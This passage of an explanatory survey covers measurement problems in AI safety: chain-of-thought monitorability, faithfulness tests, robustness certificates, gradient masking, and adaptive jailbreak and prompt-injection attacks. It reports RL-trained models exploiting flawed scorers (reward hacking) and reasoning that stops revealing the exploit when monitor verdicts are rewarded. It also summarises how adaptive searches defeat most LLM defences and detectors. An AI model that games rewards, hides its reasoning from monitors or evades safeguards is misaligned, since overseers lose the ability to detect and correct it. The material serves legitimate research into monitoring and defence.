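Neither term on the right can be negative. If I(O;Z|X) is zero, then so are I(Y;Z|X) and the uplift. But I(O;Z|X) can be large while I(Y;Z|X) is zero. Suppose a model writes a program that either cheats or doesn't and uses either a loop or recursion, with all four combinations equally likely. Reasoning that reveals only whether the program uses a loop or recursion gives 1 bit of information about the output and none about cheating.

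The derivation covers only properties of the output, so it does not apply to a model's reason for giving an answer or to whether the model suspected it was being tested.

### From the exact quantity to sixteen samples

During training, the model makes 16 attempts at each prompt, each with its own reasoning and output. The estimate for attempt i is

Îᵢ = ln [ π(oᵢ|zᵢ,x) / ((1/16) Σₖ π(oᵢ|zₖ,x)) ],

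where π(o|z,x) is the probability that the model gives output o after reasoning z. The estimate is high when an output is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the other 15 pieces. This is the contrastive estimator again, with the model's own probabilities as the scores, so its ceiling for 16 samples is ln 16, or 2.77 nats.

On average, the estimate is a lower bound on I(O;Z|X), while the theorem gives an upper limit on uplift in terms of the same quantity. These bounds don't determine whether the estimate is higher or lower than the uplift. The estimate therefore can't prove that the reasoning is useful when it is high or useless when it is low, and any connection between the estimate and uplift has to be established by experiment.

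The estimates can also be misread because Anwar and colleagues divide each one by the length of the output, so that models gain nothing by writing longer outputs. An estimate of 0.02 for an output of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore means 2 nats in total, which is too high for the bound to rule out any amount of uplift. Putting 0.02 directly into the formula would wrongly suggest that the reasoning could add at most 20 points.

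In one environment, the estimates average below zero. Like mutual information, the exact average of the formula can't be negative if the outputs are sampled from the same distribution that gives the probabilities. Dividing by length can break this guarantee. So can sampling outputs with extra randomness, as Anwar and colleagues did, if the probabilities don't include it. The result may still work as a training signal, but it is no longer a measurement in nats.

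### Errors in the monitor

The theorem concerns an ideal monitor. A real monitor's accuracy falls short by at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of two average KL divergences. The first, the *information gap*, measures how far the monitor's prediction of the output, given the reasoning, is from the model's true distribution over outputs. A monitor that reads a plan and expects the wrong program has an information gap. The second, the *elicitation error*, measures how far the monitor's judgement of the property is from the correct one when it knows the output. A monitor that would fail to recognise cheating even in the finished program has an elicitation error.

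Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models. A model that monitors itself has no information gap by definition, but it may still judge the output badly. The estimate Î reflects neither the information gap nor elicitation error. Because it uses the model's own probabilities, it includes information that other readers may be unable to extract. On a fourth task, solving simple equations, the monitor could not follow the reasoning in the run with by far the highest estimate.

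### What happened in training

Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 billion parameters in three main environments, each with a deliberate flaw in its scoring. In MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the model is rewarded if its program passes two visible tests, even if it fails a third, hidden test. In BigMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the scorer accepts any negative number as well as the right answer. In Lean4, the model translates mathematical statements into the proof language Lean and is rewarded if the result compiles, even if it has no meaningful content. The monitor uses the prompt and the reasoning to judge whether the model is exploiting the flaw.

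The table gives averages from the end of training. "Monitor" in the reward column means the model also earned reward when the monitor rated its reasoning as honest.

| Environment | Reward | Estimate | Monitor accuracy | Outputs exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Task | 0.002 | 92% | 96% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor | 0.004 | 28% | 72% |
| MBPP | Task + monitor + estimate | 0.030 | 89% | 12% |
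| BigMath | Task | −0.116 | 32% | 99% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor | −0.160 | 6% | 97% |
| BigMath | Task + monitor + estimate | 0.069 | 94% | 1% |
| Lean4 | Task | 0.019 | 16% | 85% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor | 0.023 | 1% | 98% |
| Lean4 | Task + monitor + estimate | 0.059 | 51% | 26% |

In BigMath and Lean4, the reasoning became a poor guide to the output even when the monitor's verdict did not affect the reward. Rewarding a favourable verdict made this worse. Adding the estimate to the reward sharply reduced exploitation in all three environments. That result is useful regardless of what the estimate measures.

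Anwar and colleagues computed rank correlations to check whether the estimate tracked monitor accuracy during training. A rank correlation of 1 means that two series always rise and fall together. Under the task and monitor rewards, the correlation was 0.93 in MBPP and 0.87 in BigMath. When they also rewarded the estimate, the correlation fell to 0.35 in MBPP and 0.04 in BigMath. In Lean4, it was 0.33 under the task reward alone, −0.10 with the monitor reward added, and −0.42 when the estimate was also rewarded.

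The two high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Anwar and colleagues smoothed both series and averaged them over three runs before correlating them, so neighbouring points are far from independent. Any two smooth curves that mostly fall during training will have a high rank correlation, even if they are unrelated.

The correlation may have dropped to 0.35 and 0.04 because the estimate stopped tracking monitor accuracy once the model earned reward for raising it, as Goodhart's law would predict. Or the reward may have kept both values high, leaving so little variation that the correlation would be low even if the two were still linked. The final values in MBPP and BigMath favour this more benign explanation, since both the estimate and the accuracy ended high.

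Goodhart's law fits some of the other results better. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the Lean4 experiment with a Gemma model and rewarded the estimate, the estimate rose from 0.036 to 0.060 while monitor accuracy fell from 65% to 51%. With a smaller model in MBPP, too large a reward for the estimate led to degenerate outputs and lower monitor accuracy. Models trained on a corrected score, with no reward for the estimate, ended with lower estimates but higher monitor accuracy in MBPP (0.015 and 92%) and Lean4 (0.019 and 79%). The estimate seems to separate very uninformative reasoning from the rest in two of the environments, but raising it further does not reliably help a monitor.

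A model can also raise the estimate by copying its answer into its reasoning. In Lean4, 53% of the reasoning texts contained the complete final output when the estimate was part of the reward, compared with none under the corrected score. Deleting the copied passages changed monitor accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any environment. So copying does not explain the monitor's accuracy, but it may explain part of the higher estimate in Lean4.

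Another problem with all of these comparisons is that the theorem is about uplift, but the experiments measure accuracy, which depends heavily on how common exploitation is. Under the task reward in MBPP, the monitor was right 92% of the time, but 96% of outputs exploited the flaw. A monitor that labeled every output an exploit without reading it would have been more accurate, so the near-zero estimate describes that case better than the high accuracy does.

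A monitor that always answered "honest" would come within five points of the reported accuracy in six of the table's nine rows, including the two apparent successes, MBPP and BigMath with the estimate rewarded. Much of the correlation between the estimate and accuracy may therefore reflect only that the estimate fell as exploitation spread.

Other researchers use a score that avoids this problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed a suite of tests for whether reasoning reveals an outside influence on the answer, the steps needed to solve a task, or a property of the output. OpenAI now reports results on the suite in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. For properties of the output, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor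 catches, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

### Grading the text

Having a model grade the reasoning directly takes less work. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) do this with two scales from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person could follow the text, and coverage measures whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They grade only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, on the grounds that a model that solved the problem must have done the necessary reasoning somewhere.

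Researchers checked the grader by damaging good reasoning in known ways. Garbling the text cut legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing steps lowered coverage while often leaving legibility high. Five models from 2025 scored 97% or more for legibility and 95% or more for coverage. These scores are so close to the maximum that they can be used to detect a later decline, but they hardly distinguish the models from one another.

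A complete and readable derivation need not be the one that produced the answer. When Anwar and colleagues applied the two scales to their BigMath models, average coverage was 3.27 under the task and monitor rewards and 3.33 with the estimate added. Legibility was 3.95 in both. Yet 97% of outputs exploited the flaw under the task and monitor rewards, mostly unnoticed by the monitor, compared with 1% when the estimate was added. This comparison is a little unfair because the scales are meant for correct answers, and only 1.4% of answers under the task and monitor rewards were correct. But a developer would still want a warning in such a case. Emmons and colleagues say their scores do not measure faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, and do not replace tests against models that try to avoid detection. They also advise against training on the scores, because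 of Goodhart's law.

### Changing the reasoning

Tests of faithfulness usually intervene on the text and watch the answer. *LIFT* (2025) replaces one step of the reasoning r with a false statement to get r′, and defines the faithfulness of that step as the drop in the log-probability of the answer a to the question q:

log p(a|q,r) − log p(a|q,r′).

If the answer is 80% likely after the original step and 20% likely after the false version, the drop is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the answer is equally likely after both, the drop is zero.

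*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a related measure to compare how much a hint affects a model's answers through the prompt and through the written reasoning. The researcher changes the hint in one place or the other and records each shift in the distribution of answers as a KL divergence. The score is the reasoning shift minus the prompt shift, divided by their sum. It is 1 if only the change in the reasoning affects the answers and −1 if only the change in the prompt does.

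Both measures estimate the effect of altered text, but a monitor reads unaltered text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what it writes next. A model might follow an inserted error even though it could have answered correctly without any reasoning.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two ways of testing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They gave a small Qwen model chains of two to six lookups in a list of invented facts, so they knew which answer should follow from each altered step. Editing the written step produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. Replacing the model's internal activations at that step, with the text unchanged, did so in 76.9%. The gap was 11.4 points on matched items and widest,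 at 20 points, on the easiest problems. They conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness and that its scores are best treated as upper bounds.

That conclusion is probably right in direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain. As a control, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt, which the answer certainly depends on, and this worked only 83% of the time. The activation test evidently misses some real dependence, which may account for part of the gap. The tasks were also artificial, and both models were small.

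### Influences the reasoning leaves out

A developer may want to know why a model gave an answer, which neither the answer nor a complete derivation need reveal. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, remove one attribute from a prompt, such as a patient's sex, and sample up to 2,000 responses with it and without it. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the attribute and p₀ the rate without it, then at least a share

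R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the correct answers given with the attribute must have depended on it. With rates of 50% and 40%, R is 20%. The monitorability score is the share of correct responses whose reasoning uses the attribute, divided by R and capped at 1. If 5% of the responses in this example used it, the score would be 0.25.

R is a lower bound because the attribute may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right anyway, so the score can make reasoning look more revealing than it is. A score below 1 indicates a real omission if, as Bürger and colleagues explicitly assume, an attribute with a sizeable effect is a key factor that good reasoning should mention.

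In a test of thyroid diagnosis with ten possible conditions, the patient's sex affected at least 19% of the model's correct answers, and a record entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, affected at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never mentioned either one. Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without written reasoning, so the model cannot have written the reasoning to justify an answer it had already reached. They also inserted each attribute at the point where the model had settled on its answer, keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so both attributes affected the diagnosis mostly through reasoning that did not mention them.

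These results weaken the argument, which Emmons and colleagues rely on, that models reveal their reasoning when a task is too hard to do without it. They fit the decomposition better, because I(O;Z|X) is above zero when a model needs its reasoning, but that reasoning may still omit the fact a monitor is looking for.

The score does not penalize reasoning for citing attributes that had no influence on the answer, so a model whose reasoning cited every attribute as influential would get a perfect score. Bürger and colleagues cannot reliably count these false alarms because the experiment can show that an attribute mattered but can seldom show that it did not.

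## Distance to the nearest input that fools a model

Robustness to small changes has an exact definition. Take an image x and consider every change δ that would alter a classifier's answer. The *minimum adversarial distortion* is the size of the smallest such change:

Δ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that the answer at x + δ differs from the answer at x

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 each on the original 0 to 255 scale (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

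A successful attack gives an upper bound on Δ(x), and a robustness certificate gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds at distance 1.8 and a certificate holds up to 0.5, the true distance is between 0.5 and 1.8. Δ(x) can be computed exactly only for small networks. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled past about 100,000 activations.

The same logic applies to whole test sets. A classifier's accuracy under a given attack is an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker, and the share of images that it labels correctly and that have a certificate is a lower bound.

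### Certifying with random noise

Randomised smoothing was the first certification method to work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It starts from any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives that answer with probability p, above one half, then g's answer cannot change within the radius

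R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a fraction p of the probability below it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof rests on overlap. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and if the move is short, the old and new clouds largely coincide. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most from the move. It is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and after the move it gives the original answer with probability

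Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of length 1.0 lowers this probability to 63%, still a majority, and a change of length 1.2 lowers it to 47%. Every other f keeps the probability at least as high, so the certificate holds without knowledge of the network's internals. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly either. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower confidence limit on its probability, which they put into the formula. The chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% per image, so a test of 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average. The sampling also caps the radius. If f gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the confidence limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, even if f ignores its input and the true distance is infinite. A million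 copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

On ImageNet, 49% of test images had a correct answer certified to radius 0.5, and 12% had one certified to radius 3.0. The classifier behind the second figure was right on only 44% of unaltered images, because adding more noise increases the radius but lowers accuracy. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute. It applies only to the smoothed classifier g, so it guarantees nothing about a product that deploys the base classifier f. In use, g votes over far fewer noisy copies of each image than it does during certification, and it abstains if the vote is close. An attacker can therefore force frequent abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius R.

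Rounding can make these certificates false. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for a single pixel that exploits this. It subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds 210/255 back, and outputs 1 if it recovers the input exactly and 0 if it doesn't. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1. On a computer, rounding can change the last digits, but it almost never does when the input was made by adding noise to 210/255. With σ = 0.5, the standard procedure therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255. For noisy copies of 0, the output was 1 only 46% of the time, so the smoothed classifier outputs 0 there, even though that point is 0.82 from 210/255 and inside the certified radius.

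Voráček and Hein extended the trick to colour photographs. On 1,000 images from the CIFAR-10 collection, sorted into two classes, they constructed a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They worry that a company could use such a classifier to pass a regulator's test on known images, as car makers did with diesel emissions. On the ordinary image classifiers they tested, which were not built to exploit rounding, a corrected procedure gave nearly the same certificates with almost no extra computation. Rounding is probably a minor source of error in an honest evaluation, but it is a serious loophole for anyone who wants to cheat. Since the correction adds so little computation, there is little reason to leave it out.

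### The CLEVER score

Smoothing certifies a modified classifier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted a robustness score for the original network that did not depend on any particular attack. They called it CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness).

It begins with a valid theorem that gives a lower bound on the distance from an image to the nearest input that fools the network. Let m be the network's score for its chosen class minus its score for a rival class. The rival wins only if m falls to zero. If m is 2 at the image and can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, the rival cannot win within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. The fastest rate at which m can change near the image is the *local Lipschitz constant*, L, the largest size of the gradient of m in a ball around the image. The lower bound is m/L or the radius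 of the ball, whichever is smaller.

Finding L means searching the whole ball, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions, so CLEVER estimates it by sampling. It draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computes the gradient at each point and keeps the largest from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard curve for the largest values of a bounded quantity, to these 500 maxima and uses the curve's upper end as its estimate of L.

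If the estimate of L is too low, the score is too high. If the true L in the example were 10, the guaranteed distance would be 0.2 rather than the score of 0.5. Weng and colleagues found that the curve fitted the sampled maxima well for nearly all images, but it can fit well even if every sample missed a steep region.

Weng and colleagues' own tables show that the score is not always a lower bound. For the network Inception-v3, it exceeded the ℓ2 distance of a successful attack on 25% of images when the attack aimed at the least likely class. For two other ImageNet networks, the figure was 4%. On a small network for CIFAR-10, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.60, while one attack succeeded at an average distance of 0.26. Even when the score is below the distance that an attack found, it may still be above the true minimum. Weng and colleagues stress that the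 score usually fell below the attack distances and roughly followed them, which is a fair argument for using it to compare networks but not for treating it as a guarantee.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that the error can be as large as the score allows. For example, a fragile network can be made to round its input first, moving each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. This changes each value by at most 1/255, so adversarial examples stay roughly where they were. But the rounded value is a step function of the input, flat everywhere except at its jumps. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero.

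CLEVER's theorem requires a function without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose the input has one dimension and the ramps take up a fraction 0.000001 of it. The chance that 50,000 random points all miss the ramps is

(1 − 0.000001)^50,000 ≈ 0.95.

All 512,000 of CLEVER's points would miss the ramps about 60% of the time. The estimate of L is then zero, and the score rises to its cap, the radius of the ball, which Weng and colleagues set at 5. The true slope on the ramps is a million times that of a straight line through the staircase. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so each point has more chances to hit a ramp, and the ramps would have to be about 3,000 times narrower to be missed as often. The theory sets no limit on how narrow they can be.

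Goodfellow's summary was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He added that a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed. Rounding inside a computer can also cause the method to fail, by turning small gradients into zeros.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended the score for developers who know how their own network processes an input. Such a developer can run the staircase as usual but ignore it when computing gradients, because its output is nearly equal to its input. This technique comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). On a 121-layer network for ImageNet, the average score for a random target class was 0.36 without any transformation of the input, 0.26 with a staircase that cut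 each colour channel to 3 bits, and 0.28 with JPEG compression. The transformations no longer inflated the score, and Weng and colleagues concluded that Goodfellow's concerns "can be safely eliminated".

The reply solves the staircase problem in practice for a developer who knows the staircase is there. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user aware of the cause could remove it. His main objection stands, because the substitute gradients belong to a different function from the one the network computes. The theorem therefore no longer applies to the deployed network, and L is still estimated from samples that may miss the steepest points. The technique also doesn't help when training has masked the network's gradients, since there is then no single layer to ignore.

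*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed with Goodfellow and said the method has a soundness problem. In use, however, it is easy to mistake CLEVER's estimate for a true bound. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a widely available software package, describes CLEVER as estimating a lower bound, but then says that any change below that value leaves the classification the same. That holds for a true lower bound, but not for an estimate of one. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant.

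### Gradient masking

The staircase is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples remain close by. It misleads both CLEVER and attacks that rely on gradients. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted region. If the gradient is zero, random or pointing the wrong way, the attack fails and the defence looks strong.

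Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some passed the input through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues got around these by approximating the missing derivative, averaging the gradient over the randomness, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long computation. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially, leaving four with 0% accuracy.

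*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) gives before-and-after figures for a range of networks on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite of strong attacks.

| Network | No attack | One-step attack | Many-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against one-step attacks | 71% | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained against many-step attacks | 66% | 35% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
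| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76% | 73.5% | 39% |
| Feature Scatter | 87% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39% |

The network in the first row was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and at twice the permitted change its accuracy rose to 88.5%. It had learned to make the one-step attack harmless without becoming robust. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, both published defences, kept some real robustness, but little more than half of what the many-step attack had indicated. For the other nine published defences that Gomes tested, accuracy was 1 to 8 points lower under AutoAttack than under the many-step attack, so the many-step attack, which takes less computation, gave a decent approximation.

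Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking: one-step attacks beat many-step ones; attacks without gradients beat attacks with them; attacks fail even when they may change the image without limit; random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; and a larger permitted change does not help the attacker. They warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that checking for the signs is not a conclusive test. For example, an unlimited attack reduced the accuracy of the defence Feature Scatter to zero, as it should, and an attack without gradients did only half a point better than the many-step one. Two of the five signs were therefore absent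 or barely visible, even though the defence's accuracy could still fall by another 28 points.

The usual remedy is *adaptive evaluation*, in which the evaluator designs an attack for the particular defence. Hardly any defences had been tested this way in 2017, but nearly all new ones had by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from three major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, using only existing techniques. Many of the original evaluators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

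Tramèr and colleagues also found that the attacks themselves often maximised a poor surrogate for fooling the model: a loss that could be highest on an input the model still got right. Even a perfect search could then fail to fool the model, and the evaluator would credit the defence. The fact that a paper includes an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack was good.

Adversarial training has held up best in these rounds, as it did in the tests by Uesato and colleagues. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), in its summary of the field, still describes it as robust in practice but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training.

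### Small changes and similar meanings

Even a perfect measurement of Δ(x) would leave a gap, because pixel distance is only a proxy for whether an altered image means the same thing to a person. Similarly, the set of images within a fixed distance, the *norm ball*, is a proxy for the images that deserve the same label. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues call this distance-based definition easy to formalise but incomplete. They consider the correct definition, inputs crafted to fool a network, hard to formalise.

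The norm ball around an image can contain images with a different meaning. For example, a low-resolution greyscale picture might show a display that reads 1.5, with one black pixel on a white background as the decimal point. Turning that pixel white changes the correct reading to 15, at an ℓ2 distance of 1.0. A classifier with a certificate of radius 2 around the first picture gives both pictures the same answer, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

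The ball also leaves out images with the same meaning. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening each by 8 of 255 levels is hardly visible, but the ℓ2 distance is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

about four times the radius of 3.0 at which Cohen and colleagues could certify 12% of ImageNet photographs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

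Attackers can change an image by more than its certified radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues as a case of breaking certified defences. The attack makes changes that are large in norm but look natural, such as smooth shifts of colour, so that the classifier gives the altered image a wrong label with a certificate. The theorem still holds, because it covers only changes within the original image's certified radius. But the attack shows that a certified label can be wrong, and Cullen and colleagues also objected to inferring a correct label from a certificate.

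### Language models

The norm is even less useful for text, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewording it completely can preserve its meaning. Researchers who test language models therefore seldom measure distance and instead report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or tasks in which an attacker gets the forbidden result. They want to know the rate that the best attacker could achieve, but any measured rate is a lower bound on it.

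Many of these measurements have been very weak bounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated twelve defences. Some were against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful content out of a model, and others were against prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. The original evaluations mostly used fixed lists of old attacks or generic automated searches, and reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Searches that kept adjusting to the defence's responses succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

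Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. One marks the text the model should trust, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. On a standard set of attacks against AI agents, the attack success rate was as low as 1%, but under the adaptive search it was above 95% for both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every test case. Separate detectors that screen the text did little better. The search evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the most resistant, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

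Knowing the defence's design helped the attacker in one case, MELON, which runs an agent a second time on a dummy task to expose injected instructions. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the second run and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design. An evaluator who kept the design secret would have reported 76%.

In a competition with more than 500 participants, people collectively broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. The human result pools many people's efforts, so it does not describe a typical attacker. Nasr and colleagues likewise gave their searches ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. They still consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks.

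The figures for a single defence can also depend heavily on the attack used. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, and attacked each with a search that accounted for that safeguard. A guard model, which classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the others made no detectable difference. But a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model with one thirtieth of the search budget.

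One of the ineffective safeguards was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On prompts that were not designed to evade it, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, meaning it had a 93% chance of scoring a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the search had moved their scores into the harmless range.

Developers often respond by stacking safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each let through 20% of attacks and fail independently, only 4% get past both. In general, for failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the failures, the share is

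p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

With ρ = 0.5, the two safeguards let through 12%, three times as much. The formula requires both safeguards to face the same prompts. An evaluator who attacks each one separately gets different prompts for each, so they cannot calculate ρ from the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared estimates built from separate measurements with the results of direct attacks on the assembled stack. The estimates were too low wherever the data could distinguish them from the direct results.

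A success rate also depends on the method used to judge success. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven language models and found that Llama-3.1-8B appeared the most vulnerable under a rule-based judge, but Mistral-7B did under a judge that assessed the content of the responses. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because an automated judge is a model that an attack can fool too. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that the reductions in attack success reported for different defences are not comparable across attacks, models, judges and budgets. They recommend testing a defence both on attacks its developers have not seen and on attacks that adapt to it, because a defence can pass the first test by suppressing familiar attacks and still fail the second.

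## Distance between a trained model and its starting point

A norm ball limits how far an attacker may move an input. Developers often set a similar limit during training, on how far a language model may move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, a scorer rewards each one, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. It is most reliable on responses like those it learned from, and a model that trains against it for long enough may find responses that score well for bad reasons. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, developers therefore usually maximise

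average reward − β D(π‖π_ref),

where π is the model in training, or policy, π_ref is a frozen reference, usually the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the KL divergence. The hope is that a model that stays close to the reference also stays where the reward is accurate.

### Two estimates of the divergence

The exact divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,120 responses of 1,024 tokens, so nobody can compute it. Developers instead sample responses from the model and compare the probabilities that the model and the reference give them. Two estimators are common, both from a note by the researcher John Schulman. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response y,

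K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r.

In practice, developers compute these for each token and add them up.

Suppose a model answers yes half the time and no half the time, while the reference answers yes 25% of the time. The true divergence is 0.144 nats. K1 is 0.69 when the model answers yes and −0.41 when it answers no, while K3 is 0.19 for yes and 0.09 for no. Both average to the true value, so both are unbiased. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less and is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers another way to reduce variance without introducing bias.

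### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

Training doesn't use the value of the divergence directly. It uses the gradient, which indicates how the divergence would change if the model's parameters changed. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied what happens to the gradient when developers put K1 or K3 into a training program. For any estimator k(y), the product rule gives

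∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln π(y)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient and E for the average over responses sampled from the model. The first term on the right covers changes in the estimate for a given response. The second covers changes in how often the model gives each response.

Developers can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that training lowers. The software then differentiates the estimate at the sampled responses but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so it computes only the first term of the formula. They can instead subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, in which case the software computes only the second term. Either way, the result is correct only if the missing term is zero.

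For K1 the first term is always zero. The reference does not change, so ∇K1 = ∇ln π(y), and

E[∇ln π(y)] = Σ π(y) × ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the right gradient, while putting it in the loss only adds noise and does not restrain the model on average, however large β is.

In the yes-or-no example, the divergence rises at a rate of 1.10 as the probability of yes increases. The table gives the average rate each configuration produces and what Shah and colleagues saw in training.

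| Estimator | Placement | Rate in the example (correct: 1.10) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 1.10 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | 0.10 | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | 1.00 | Stable |

Subtracting K3 from the reward can even push the model away from the reference. Suppose the model now answers yes 10% of the time and the reference does so 50% of the time. The penalty should make yes more likely. But K3 is large whenever the two probabilities differ greatly, in either direction, so it is 2.39 for yes and 0.14 for no. Subtracting it therefore lowers the reward for yes more than the reward for no. K1 is −1.61 for yes, so subtracting it raises the reward for yes.

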